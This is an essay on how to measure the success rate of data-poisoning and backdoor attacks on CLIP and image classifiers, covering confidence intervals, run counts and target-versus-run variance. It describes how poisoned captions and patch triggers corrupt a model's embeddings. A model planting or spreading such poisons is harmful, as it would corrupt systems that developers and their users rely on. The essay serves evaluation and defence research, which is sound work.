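# Measuring how often data poisoning succeeds when every pretraining run is expensive

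## What an attack success rate is, and why one trained model cannot establish it

In data poisoning, an attacker plants a small number of harmful examples in a machine-learning model's training set, so that a developer who trains on them without noticing produces a model that misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. The attack worries researchers because developers now collect text and images for large models automatically from the web, almost anyone can publish there, and nobody checks the whole collection by hand.

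To judge how dangerous an attack is, we need to know how often it succeeds. The same poisoned examples may work in one training run and fail in another, and some images are much easier to attack than others. The obvious experiment is to train many models on poisoned data and count the successes, but this takes a lot of compute. Each of the smaller models in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) took roughly 100 GPU-hours to train. Researchers have therefore looked for designs that need fewer runs, usually by making an extra assumption. Before judging those designs, it helps to define "attack success rate" precisely, because its meaning is less obvious than the phrase suggests.

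### How CLIP learns, and how it comes to label an image

Most of the relevant experiments use CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, called an embedding. Image and text embeddings share one space, so the angle between them measures how well an image and a sentence match. The training is contrastive, which means that the encoders take a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs and learn to pick out the $N$ true pairings from the $N \times N$ possible ones.

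Write $z_j^I$ for the embedding of the $j$-th image in the batch and $z_j^T$ for the embedding of its caption, both of length 1. The loss, in the notation of Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_j^T\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau)} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_k^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau)}$$

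The inner product $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so it equals 1 when they point the same way. The fraction in the left-hand sum is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image $j$ among all $N$ captions in the batch. The right-hand sum does the reverse, scoring how well the model finds the right image for each caption. The model learns the temperature $\tau$ along with its other parameters, and a small $\tau$ makes small differences in similarity count for more. A model that had learned nothing and gave every option equal probability would have a loss of $\ln N$, about 10.4 at the batch size of 32,768 that Radford and colleagues used. Training lowers the loss by moving each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions.

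This loss doesn't use classes such as "dog" or "truck", so a user who wants class labels has to put a classifier on top of the trained encoders. In zero-shot classification, the user writes a caption for every class ("A photo of a dog."), embeds the captions with the text encoder, and gives the image the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity to it. For a linear probe, the user instead freezes the image encoder and trains a linear classifier on its embeddings of labelled images. Radford and colleagues found that the two methods tend to do well on the same datasets (a correlation of 0.82), but that zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 percentage points lower on most datasets. The two classifiers can also disagree about a given image.

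### Two attacks, and an indirect route to the label

Carlini and Terzis, the first to study poisoning of image-text models of this kind, tried two attacks. In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks one target image and one wrong label. The poisoned examples pair that image with captions that describe the wrong label, and the attack succeeds if the trained model gives the target that label. In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks a trigger, such as a small patterned patch, and wants the model to give a chosen label to *any* image that carries it. The poisoned examples are many different images, each with the patch and a caption about the chosen label. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes the trigger as moving an image's embedding towards the attacker's concept. In both attacks, the attacker wants the model to behave normally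 on all other inputs.

An attacker who can add a mislabelled image to an ordinary supervised dataset controls the outcome fairly directly, because the model learns to output the label. The attacker has less control over CLIP, because the poison influences an embedding, and a classifier that someone else builds later assigns the label. The embedding also may not move as planned. The loss on a poisoned pair falls if the image encoder moves the image towards the caption, but it falls equally well if the text encoder moves the caption towards the image, which doesn't help an attacker who wants to corrupt the image encoder. Carlini and Terzis dealt with this by using varied captions, reasoning that moving one image is simpler for the model than moving every caption.

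A success rate on CLIP therefore describes an encoder together with a classifier. In Carlini and Terzis's targeted poisoning experiments, the linear probe was vulnerable exactly when the zero-shot classifier was. With backdoors, however, some models were vulnerable under zero-shot classification but safe under a linear probe, so a backdoor success rate is incomplete unless it is reported with the classifier used.

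### An average over what?

A single attempt has a yes-or-no result. Let $S = 1$ if the model gives the input the attacker's chosen label and $S = 0$ otherwise. (A mistake of some other kind normally counts as a failure: *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), a study of defences for image classifiers, excludes images that the model puts into a third class.) The attack success rate is the probability that $S = 1$, and a probability only means something once it is clear what varies from one attempt to the next. For an attack on CLIP the list is roughly this:

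- the random seed $s$, which determines the initial weights and the order in which the model sees the data;
- the target image or, for a backdoor, the trigger, written $t$;
- the wrong label $y$;
- the choice of poisons $P$, meaning which images and captions the attacker plants;
- for a backdoor, the test input $x$ that carries the trigger.

The rate is then

$$\text{ASR} = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,t,\,y,\,P,\,x}\,[\,S\,]$$

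with the dataset, the poison count, the architecture, the training recipe and the classifier all held fixed. Any of the five can also be held fixed, and then it drops out of the average and becomes one of the conditions.

There is evidence that several of these matter a good deal. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) reports large variation across initial weights, because some initialisations already made errors on the attacked group more likely, so fewer poisons were enough. *MetaPoison* (2020) shows success rates that differ sharply between target images of the same class. The choice of poisons gets less attention, but *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), a study of language models, varied it by drawing the poisoned examples from a pool of 5,200 with three different seeds. It reports the mean and standard deviation over the three resulting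 runs.

The strictest designs redraw every random element for each trial. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, criticised earlier experiments on image classifiers for sometimes relying on one initialisation or one target image. For each trial in their own benchmark, they randomly chose one of ten saved models, a target, a class for the attacker to draw on and the images to alter, and they averaged the results over 100 trials. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* similarly runs 20 trials, each with a random target or trigger, adversarial class, set of poisons and initialisation. Such an average estimates the chance that an attack on a random target, with a random label, works in a random run. A study that repeatedly attacks one image with new seeds estimates only that image's vulnerability, which is also a legitimate thing to measure,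 but there is little sense in comparing it with the average over random targets.

More recent work on CLIP still fixes some of these choices. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses "umbrella" as its target label and, for lack of computing power, pretrains on 3 million pairs, where OpenAI used 400 million. Its backdoor results therefore cover only that label at that scale. They may well carry over to other labels, but an experiment with one label cannot show that they do.

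The conditions held fixed across runs need as much care as those that vary randomly. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced two published attacks under settings close to the original ones and got success rates of 92% and 88%. When they added ordinary data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images), the rates dropped to 51% and 19%. Running more seeds under the original settings would not have revealed this drop.

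### Test images and training runs

Papers use "attack success rate" for both the share of triggered test images that one model misclassifies and the share of trained models in which the attack works. Researchers can measure either one for a backdoor, because they can test a backdoored model on thousands of triggered images, while a targeted attack on one image gives one yes or no per trained model. Yang and colleagues report 78% for a backdoor on undefended CLIP, which is the share of 300 patched test images on which the attack worked in a single pretraining run. Carlini and Terzis, measuring targeted poisoning, trained 32 models and calculated the fraction that gave the target the wrong label.

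Three hypothetical backdoors show how much the two quantities can differ. Each cell gives the share of triggered images that the model from that run misclassifies as the attacker intended.

| Attack | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average share of images | Runs with a share above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 of 4 |
| B | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 2 of 4 |
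| C | 95% | 35% | 40% | 30% | 50% | 1 of 4 |

The average share of triggered images that the model gets wrong is the same in every row. A developer facing attack A gets a model that is wrong on half of the triggered images. A developer facing attack B is equally likely to get a perfectly good model or one that the attacker controls completely. The last column also depends on the threshold the researcher sets for counting an attack as working. With a threshold of 40%, attack A works in every run. A researcher who could afford only Run 1 would call B a perfect attack and C nearly perfect.

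Testing one model on more images does not show how much the attack's success varies between training runs. Suppose a team trains one poisoned model, shows it 10,000 triggered images and finds that it misclassifies 8,000 of them. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 79.2% to 80.8%. That interval is correct for that model, so another 10,000 images of the same kind would give about 80% again. If the team changed the seed and trained again, the new model might misclassify 5% of the images or 99%, and the team could not tell which from the first model's results.

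The algebra is short. Let $\theta_r$ be the share of all possible triggered images that the model from run $r$ misclassifies, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of $\theta_r$ over runs. If a team trains $m$ models and tests each on its own random sample of $n$ images, its estimate of $\mu$ has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta_r(1-\theta_r)]}{mn}$$

Extra test images shrink only the right-hand term. If $\mu$ is 50% and the standard deviation between runs is 30 points, one run with 10,000 images gives a standard error of 30 points, almost all of it from the difference between runs. Ten runs with 100 images each give a standard error of about 9.6 points, with a tenth as many images in total. For this reason, statisticians call the training run the unit of replication. It is tempting to count images instead because they are nearly free and runs are expensive.

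The usual correction for grouped outcomes cannot give a valid standard error from a single run. Outcomes from one run form a group, as do benchmark questions about the same passage of text. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) examines this correction, which adds to the variance the products of deviations from the mean for every pair of outcomes in the same group. In simulations with little data, the resulting intervals still missed the true value too often. With only one group, the deviations sum to zero, so the added term cancels the original variance and the standard error is zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found that for texts nested within authors, an accurate interval needs both a reduced sample size and the right degrees of freedom. With $m$ runs, an estimate of the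 variance between them has $m - 1$ degrees of freedom, so a single run gives zero.

If an attack clearly works in a single training run, then it *can* work under those conditions. That is enough for some purposes, such as warning developers that a threat exists. But one run doesn't show how often the attack would work, and reporting a percentage alongside the result may lead people to read it as a frequency.

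### Intervals for a handful of runs

Once each run counts as one success or one failure, the statistics are those of coin tosses. With $k$ successes in $n$ independent runs the estimate is $\hat p = k/n$, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Schwarzschild and colleagues' 92% has a margin of 2.71 points, which is what this formula gives for 100 trials. The textbook 95% interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}$, is unreliable in small samples. It is worst when every run has the same outcome, because the standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a point. Even with 100 observations, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations.

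There are two common replacements. The Wilson interval, with $z = 1.96$, is

$$\frac{n\hat p + \tfrac12 z^2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p) + \tfrac14 z^2}$$

As Anglin explains, its midpoint is the success rate one would get after adding about four imaginary observations to the data, half of them successes and half failures, which keeps the interval from collapsing at 0% or 100%. The exact interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the rate at which $k$ or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, and this guarantee makes it wider.

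| Result | Textbook interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 15% to 85% | 22% to 78% | 16% to 84% |
| 8 of 8 | 100% to 100% | 68% to 100% | 63% to 100% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% to 100% | 44% to 100% | 29% to 100% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 56% | 0% to 71% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to the exact interval, which they consider too wide in practice. That seems reasonable for eight runs or more, but at three runs the exact interval's coverage guarantee is probably worth the extra width. If the true rate is 43%, all three runs will succeed about 8% of the time, and the Wilson interval, which then starts at 44%, will exclude the true rate.

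Eight runs with four successes are therefore compatible with an attack that usually fails and with one that usually works. Three runs, a common number of seeds in machine learning, are even less informative. If the true success rate is $p$, all three runs succeed with probability $p^3$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 37%. Three successes out of three therefore show, with one-sided 95% confidence, only that the rate is above about 37%. By the same arithmetic, three failures out of three are compatible with a true rate of nearly 63%, so an attack that fails against a defence in all three runs may still succeed more often than not.

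All of this assumes that the runs are independent draws from the population that the claim is about. The interval is still valid if targets differ in difficulty, provided that each run gets a freshly drawn target. If every run attacks the same image, the interval is valid for that image only. Designs that repeat runs on each of several targets fall in between. *Witches' Brew* (2020), a study of targeted poisoning on image classifiers, tested 10 random combinations of poisons and target on 8 newly initialised models each, for 80 outcomes. For one setting with an average success rate of 32.5%, it reports a standard error of 12.3 points. Eighty independent outcomes would have given 5.2 points, and ten would have given 14.8. For a claim about targets in general, the 80 runs therefore gave not much more information than ten independent runs would have.

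The formulas also give the number of runs needed to call an attack rare. A researcher needs 29 runs without a single success to put the one-sided 95% bound below 10%, and 299 to put it below 1%. At 100 GPU-hours per model, even the 29 runs take 2,900 GPU-hours, and they cover only one poison count and one training recipe.

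## Thirty-two CLIP models per estimate: the direct measurement

Carlini and Terzis trained 32 CLIP models to estimate how often targeted poisoning succeeds, and another 32 for each backdoor setting they tested. The first version of their paper is from June 2021. For the final version, which they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022, they changed the image encoder, the criterion for success and most of the headline numbers. Many later papers repeat the study's figures, and *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a review of the field, still treats the study as foundational.

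### Three poisons among three million pairs

In the final version, Carlini and Terzis attacked CLIP with its default ResNet-50 image encoder. They trained it on two datasets of captioned images from the internet, Conceptual Captions (3 million pairs) and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs. For each experiment, they drew a target image at random from the Conceptual Captions validation images and a wrong label at random from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset. They then planted between 1 and 512 poisons, trained the model and checked which label it gave the target.

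With three poisons in Conceptual Captions, the attack succeeded about 40% of the time under zero-shot classification. With 15 poisons in YFCC, it succeeded about 20% of the time. We can attribute these successes to the poisons without a control group. A model that mislabelled images at random would assign the attacker's label about once in 1,000 attempts, so the chance of even one success in 32 models would be about 3%.

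Both results have the same poison rate, one per million pairs, but YFCC had five times as many poisons and half the success rate. This is at best weak evidence that poisoning at the same rate succeeds less often in a larger dataset, because the counts are small. Out of 32 models, 40% is 13 successes and 20% is six or seven. If the two true success rates were equal, a gap as large as 13 against 6 would still turn up about one time in ten (by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts).

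The first version reports a higher success rate, 60% with only two poisons. It counted an attack as successful if the attacker's label was among the model's top five guesses out of 1,000, whereas the final version requires the label to come first. The 60% and 40% figures therefore use different definitions of success. The first version also used a different image encoder, with 29.6 million parameters.

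Carlini and Terzis had also tried a more detailed measure, the mean rank of the attacker's label among the 1,000 classes, from 0 at the bottom to 999 at the top, but found it too noisy. Suppose the label ranks 999 in 31 models and 0 in one. That one failed attack lowers the mean to 968 and raises the standard deviation to 177. Yes-or-no outcomes can't vary that widely, but each carries less information, so the researcher needs more of them.

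### Which targets went into which models

Carlini and Terzis don't explain in the final version how they assigned targets to models, so the 40% could describe either random targets or one image attacked 32 times. They say they chose a random target "in each experiment", which fits the first reading better but doesn't rule out the second.

Another clue in the first version is that, to save compute, Carlini and Terzis performed ten poisoning attacks in every model they trained. They could do this because each targeted attack concerns a single image. Moving a photograph of a dog towards "basketball" and moving a photograph of a car towards "teapot" require different changes, and the researcher can check each image separately after training.

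What they don't say is whether the ten attacks in a model had the same poison count. I can see two designs that fit:

- Each model contained one target at every poison count. Doubling the count from 1 to 512 gives ten counts, so this would use up the ten attacks exactly. (The range in the first version starts at 2, which gives nine.) Every point on the curve would then rest on 32 outcomes, all from the same 32 models.
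- Each model contained ten targets at the same poison count. Every point would then rest on up to 320 outcomes, and every poison count would need its own models.

The compute required makes the first design, in which all ten poison counts share 32 models, more plausible. Training a model took about 100 GPU-hours on Conceptual Captions and about 600 on YFCC. The targeted experiments would have taken 3,200 GPU-hours on Conceptual Captions and 19,200 on YFCC with shared models, or 32,000 and 192,000 with separate models for each count. All the experiments in the first version together took 20,000 GPU-hours, for over 400 models at 48 GPU-hours each.

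If this reconstruction is right, a target with three poisons sat in a training set with 1,023 poisons in total, counting those for the other nine targets. The poison rate would then be 0.034%, compared with the headline figure of 0.0001%. The extra poisons may be harmless, since they concern other images, but the first version reports no test of this. The points on the curve would also not be independent, because a run that happened to be easy to poison would raise the success rate at every count. A smooth curve would therefore be weaker evidence than ten separate experiments that agreed.

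### One backdoor per model

This saving doesn't apply to backdoors, because Carlini and Terzis could train only one backdoor per model. In the first version of their paper, they say this raised the cost of training by a factor of ten.

A backdoor is supposed to work on every image with the trigger, so it is hard to measure two backdoor attacks in one training run. Suppose we want the success rates for 150 and for 300 poisoned images with the same patch. If we put both sets in one training set with the same label, we have a single attack with 450 poisons. If we give the sets different labels, the model is trained to give contradictory outputs for the same patch. Using two different patches would avoid this contradiction, but a model might learn to treat small square patches alike, so that each attack affects the other's result. We would have to rule that out before treating the outcomes as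 separate measurements.

So each backdoor setting needed 32 models of its own. Carlini and Terzis put the cost of three settings at about 10,000 GPU-hours and print the product 3 × 32 × 12. As written, this comes to 1,152. It works if the 12 stands for hours on a machine with eight GPUs, the hardware they describe in the first version:

$$3 \text{ settings} \times 32 \text{ models} \times 12 \text{ hours} \times 8 \text{ GPUs} = 9{,}216 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

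Twelve hours on eight GPUs is 96 GPU-hours, which also agrees with their figure of about 100 per model. At that rate, a full curve with ten poison counts would have taken about 32,000 GPU-hours, and they used the backdoor z-score, which needs less compute, for the rest of their backdoor experiments.

In the main backdoor result, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time when 300 of the 3 million images (0.01%) carried the patch. (The final version misprints one of the smaller rates, 150 images in 3 million, as 0.0005% instead of 0.005%.) If the 50% means 16 of 32 models, the 95% Wilson interval is 34% to 66%.

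Later papers often cite the poison rates without the success rates. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) says that triggers in as little as 0.01% of the data can "reliably" cause the chosen misclassification, and that targeted poisoning is even more effective because it needs only 0.0001%. In the original experiments, the backdoor worked about half the time at 0.01%, and targeted poisoning worked 40% of the time or less at 0.0001%. Those success rates are high enough to alarm a developer, but too low to call the attacks reliable. The two poison rates are points the original authors chose to highlight on a curve, not thresholds at which attacks begin to work.

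### What 32 runs can distinguish

If the 40% success rate represents 13 successes in 32 independent runs, the 95% Wilson interval is 25.5% to 57.7%. The experiment shows beyond reasonable doubt that three poisons can be enough, and it rules out success rates that are very low or close to 100%. The true rate could still be anywhere from about one in four to slightly more than half.

Comparisons between settings are harder still, because both sides are uncertain. Say one attack succeeds 40% of the time and a variant succeeds 50% of the time, and we want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of runs we need for each attack is

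$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.24 + 0.25)}{0.01} \approx 385$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, called power. At 100 GPU-hours per model, 385 runs take 38,500 GPU-hours for each of the two attacks. With only 32 runs per attack, the power is about 13%, so the experiment would miss the difference about seven times out of eight.

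The table shows how larger samples would help when the observed rate is about 40%. The third column gives the lowest rate above that which a comparison with the same number of runs on each side would detect with 80% power.

| Models per setting | 95% Wilson interval | Detectable against 40% | GPU-hours, Conceptual Captions | GPU-hours, YFCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 26% to 58% | 73% | 3,200 | 19,200 |
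| 100 | 31% to 50% | 59% | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| 385 | 35% to 45% | 50% | 38,500 | 231,000 |

These figures assume that the two settings use different models and targets. If both settings use the same targets, a paired comparison can need fewer runs, because differences in difficulty between images partly cancel.

With samples of this size, finding no significant difference is only weak evidence that two methods work equally well. In the first version, Carlini and Terzis report that captions built from CLIP's own classification prompts didn't succeed significantly more often than captions from the training data. The two may work equally well, but an advantage of 10 or even 20 percentage points could also have gone unnoticed. They wrote that even with 32 models behind every data point, the margins of error made it difficult to draw statistically valid conclusions.

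Carlini and Terzis draw a shaded band around their curve and describe it as one standard deviation. This could be the standard deviation of single outcomes, each 0 or 1, which is 49 percentage points when the success rate is 40%. That figure can be calculated from the rate, so it adds no information. The band could also be the standard deviation of the *estimated rate*, its standard error, which is 8.7 points for 32 runs at the same rate. This reading is more useful, and under it the band at three poisons would cover roughly 32% to 49%.

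A band of one standard error contains the true rate about two times in three. A reader who mistakes it for a 95% interval will think the experiment is about twice as precise as it is. Two settings don't necessarily differ just because their bands don't overlap. If the bands of two independent estimates just touch, the estimates are two standard errors apart, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 16% of the time if the true rates were equal. The band also covers only one training recipe.

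It is clearer to report both the standard deviation across seeds and a confidence interval for the mean, and to label each. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), a study of a defence for language-model agents, reports the standard deviation $s$ across four seeds of its main classifier, alongside a 95% interval for the mean, $\bar z \pm t_{0.975,\,n-1}\, s/\sqrt{n}$. The factor $t$ accounts for the error in estimating $s$ from only a few seeds. For four seeds it is 3.18, so the interval extends 1.6 standard deviations on either side of the mean. For three seeds the interval extends 2.5. With so few runs, a plot with bands of one standard deviation makes the estimate of the mean look more precise than it is.

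### Whether a few models are enough afterwards

Carlini and Terzis suggest that later researchers won't have to repeat all this, because they can take the best settings and train only a few models. A few models are enough if, for example, an attack works nearly every time and a defence stops it nearly every time. If four undefended models all fall to the attack and four defended models all resist it, the difference is significant at the 5% level, because the probability of so clean a split by chance is 2 in 70, or about 3%. With three of each, the probability is 10%, which is too high.

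Thirty-two models per estimate are too few to reliably detect a halving of moderate success rates like those in the headline results. Detecting a drop from 40% to 20% with 80% power would take about 80 models with the defence and 80 without. A researcher could use fewer models by adding many more poisons, so that the undefended attack almost always succeeds. But this would test the defence against a much heavier attack than three poisons in 3 million pairs, and the result may be a poor guide to how the defence performs against the lighter one.

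Choosing the best settings from noisy estimates also tends to overstate how well they work. If ten variants of an attack all truly succeed 40% of the time and each is tested on 32 models, the highest of the ten measured success rates will be about 53% on average, by luck. A team that adopts that variant and trains three more models can't detect the error, because three outcomes are too few to distinguish 40% from 53%.

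The best settings for an attack may also stop being the best, or stop working at all, when the training recipe changes. The evidence for this comes from language models. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) trained 36 pairs of poisoned models, and the intended difference within each pair was the learning rate, $5\times10^{-6}$ or $1\times10^{-5}$. It counted an attack as successful if its success rate on test inputs was at least 60%. At the higher learning rate 16 of the 36 attacks succeeded, and at the lower rate none did. The experiment covers one model family, and the researchers could not confirm that the seeds matched for half of the pairs, but a gap of 16 to 0 is hard to explain by differences in seeds. Two competent teams might well choose learning rates that differ by a factor of two, and a team that used only the lower rate here would have concluded that the poisons were harmless.

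CLIP researchers change the training recipe between studies. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data) in the first version of their paper. Yang and colleagues trained for 24 on a random million pairs, and say that longer training makes a model easier to poison. So researchers need to test a setting that was best in 2021 with at least a few undefended runs under the new recipe before using it as a baseline.

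Nobody seems to have published an independent repeat with 32 pretraining runs per setting, and later studies mostly have a different design. *CleanCLIP* (2023), a study of a defence, poisoned 1,500 images of Conceptual Captions in most of its backdoor attacks, five times the number at which Carlini and Terzis found 50% success. It also used "banana" as the target label throughout. This is a reasonable way to get a strong attack to test a defence against, but it can't confirm the 50% figure.

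*ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent counterpart to the targeted experiment. Yao and colleagues also trained CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, and they drew 24 random targets and 24 random ImageNet labels. Each target had 35 poisoned captions in a dataset of a million pairs. On a subset of Conceptual Captions, their new method for writing captions succeeded on 95.83% of the targets (23 of 24), against 62.5% (15 of 24) for an earlier method. The results on the YFCC subset are also multiples of 1/24. One trained model per setting would produce such results, and Yao and colleagues describe no repeated runs. Relative to the size of the dataset, each target had 35 times as many poisons as in the three-poison experiment, so the high success rate neither confirms nor contradicts the original 40%.

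Repeating only that estimate, with 32 new models on Conceptual Captions, would take the same 3,200 GPU-hours. Yang and colleagues cite this figure as their reason for not following the 32-model design, and instead poisoned sixteen images in a single run.

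## Nine hundred attacks repeated eight times: how much depends on the target

A researcher with enough compute to train 32 models could attack 32 images once each, or 8 images four times each. The better choice depends on how much of the variation in outcomes comes from the images and how much from luck in training. Nobody seems to have published the repeated CLIP runs needed to measure this, but small image classifiers train in an hour or two, so researchers can repeat the same attack on them many times.

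In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 900 attacks, training eight models for each from different random initial weights. (The first version of the paper, *Not All Samples Are Equal* by Xu, Lu and colleagues, came out in September 2025.) They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The attacks targeted the first 100 plane images in the test set, with one attack per image for each of the nine wrong labels. The poison rate was 1%. A run took up to 1 hour 40 minutes, about a sixtieth of the time needed to train a CLIP model on Conceptual Captions.

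The attack was gradient matching, the method from *Witches' Brew*. The attacker alters training images too slightly for a person to notice and leaves their labels correct. The attacker chooses the changes so that a training step on the altered images also moves the model towards the wrong label for the target.

The attacks succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, but few individual attacks had a rate near that. The middle column below shows what would happen if all 900 attacks had the same 78.94% chance of success in every trial.

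| Successes in eight trials | Expected if all attacks were equally hard | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 58.67% |
| 4 to 7 | 84% | 23.89% |
| 0 to 3 | 1% | 17.44% |

Most of the attacks worked every time and about one in six failed more than half the time, a pattern that random variation in training can't explain.

Both the image and the wrong label matter, but the image seems to matter more. In a later experiment on 100 planes, the average success rate was 57% for the hardest wrong label and 74% for the easiest, a gap of 17 points. For a single label, the standard deviation between planes was 35 to 42 points. Some of that spread is noise from having only eight trials. Xu and colleagues also chose planes that were unusually hard or easy to classify, which exaggerates the spread.

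The sharp differences between targets in *MetaPoison* came from 20 planes that the attacker wanted the model to label as frogs. (The text gives 20 training runs per plane, and the caption of the plot gives 12.) In the same study, luck in training did decide the outcome for one photograph of a bird. The researchers trained 300 models on the same 500 poisons, and the attack succeeded in about half of them. Remaking the poisons five more times with new random seeds gave almost the same distribution of results, so the seed used to make them hardly mattered for this bird. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that susceptibility also varies between groups of inputs in linear models, and that it varies more when the model is accurate on clean data.

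### Target, run and residual

Write $S_{tr}$ for the outcome $S$ of attacking target $t$ in run $r$. We can split it into

$$S_{tr} = \mu + a_t + b_r + e_{tr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average success rate, and $a_t$ is how much easier than average this target is, with the wrong label the attacker has chosen for it. The run effect $b_r$ is how much easier this run is to poison for *every* target, perhaps because of its initial weights. The residual $e_{tr}$ is whatever luck this target has in this run alone. If the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

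$$\mu(1-\mu) = \sigma_T^2 + \sigma_R^2 + \sigma_E^2$$

With one target per run, we can't separate $\sigma_R^2$ from $\sigma_E^2$, because we never see the results for two targets in the same run. We can still estimate the share of the variance between targets, $\rho = \sigma_T^2 / \mu(1-\mu)$, if some targets are attacked more than once.

The three figures from the 900 attacks put $\rho$ between 0.32 and 0.80, depending on how the attacks that didn't succeed every time were distributed. *Witches' Brew* allows another estimate. If a study attacks $k$ targets in $m$ runs each, the variance of its estimated success rate is

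$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{km}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

*Witches' Brew* uses ten targets with eight runs each and reports a standard error for every setting, so we can solve for $\rho$. In the nine settings with success rates between 30% and 92%, $\rho$ ranges from 0.05 to 0.80, with a median of 0.47. Ten targets are too few for any one of these values to be reliable, but 0.5 looks like a reasonable working figure. It would mean that the target accounts for half the variance.

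### Thirty-two targets once, or eight targets four times

Suppose an attack succeeds 40% of the time on average. With 32 targets attacked once each, $m = 1$ and $\rho$ drops out of the formula. The standard error is 8.7 points however much the targets differ. With 8 targets attacked four times each, it depends on $\rho$:

| Share of variance between targets, $\rho$ | Standard error, 32 targets once | Standard error, 8 targets four times | Independent runs that 8 × 4 is worth |
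|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7 points | 8.7 points | 32 |
| 0.2 | 8.7 points | 11.0 points | 20 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 points | 13.7 points | 13 |
| 0.8 | 8.7 points | 16.0 points | 9 |

For estimating the average success rate over random targets, using 32 different targets is never worse than repeating fewer targets, and at $\rho = 0.5$ the repeats waste more than half the compute.

The 32 single attacks can't show whether some targets are more vulnerable than others. We would expect about 13 successes if every target had a 40% chance, but also if the attack always worked on 40% of images and never on the rest. The design with repeats easily distinguishes these cases, because all four runs would agree for only about one of the eight targets in the first case and for all eight in the second. A developer would want to know which is true, because in the second case some images are safe and others are certain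 to be misclassified.

Four runs still give little information about any one target, since four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate as low as 51% (the lower end of the Wilson interval). Someone who cares about one particular image, such as the photograph on an identity document, should attack that image in all 32 runs.

The studies of small classifiers had a further reason to repeat. Their attackers have to compute the poisons for each target, and for *MetaPoison* this took about 6 GPU-hours per set of 500. Once the poisons exist, another run on the same target costs only the training. If preparing a new target costs $c_T$ and training a model costs $c_R$, the most efficient number of runs per target is

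$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_T}{c_R}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, a researcher should repeat each attack three times if preparing the target takes nine times as many GPU-hours as training. In the 32-model CLIP experiment, training took $c_R = 100$ GPU-hours, while preparing a target took almost none ($c_T \approx 0$) because the attacker only had to pair an image with some captions. Repeating attacks therefore saves no compute on CLIP, and an evaluator who wants the average success rate should use a new target every time.

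### Predicting which targets are hard

If we knew in advance which targets were hard, we could make sure that a small sample contained the right mix. Xu and colleagues propose four measures of difficulty that don't require running an attack. Two of them come from watching a model train on clean data. For ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), the researcher trains $M$ clean models for $N$ epochs and calculates how often they label the target correctly along the way:

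$$\text{EPA} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{f_{i,j}(x_t) = y_t\}$$

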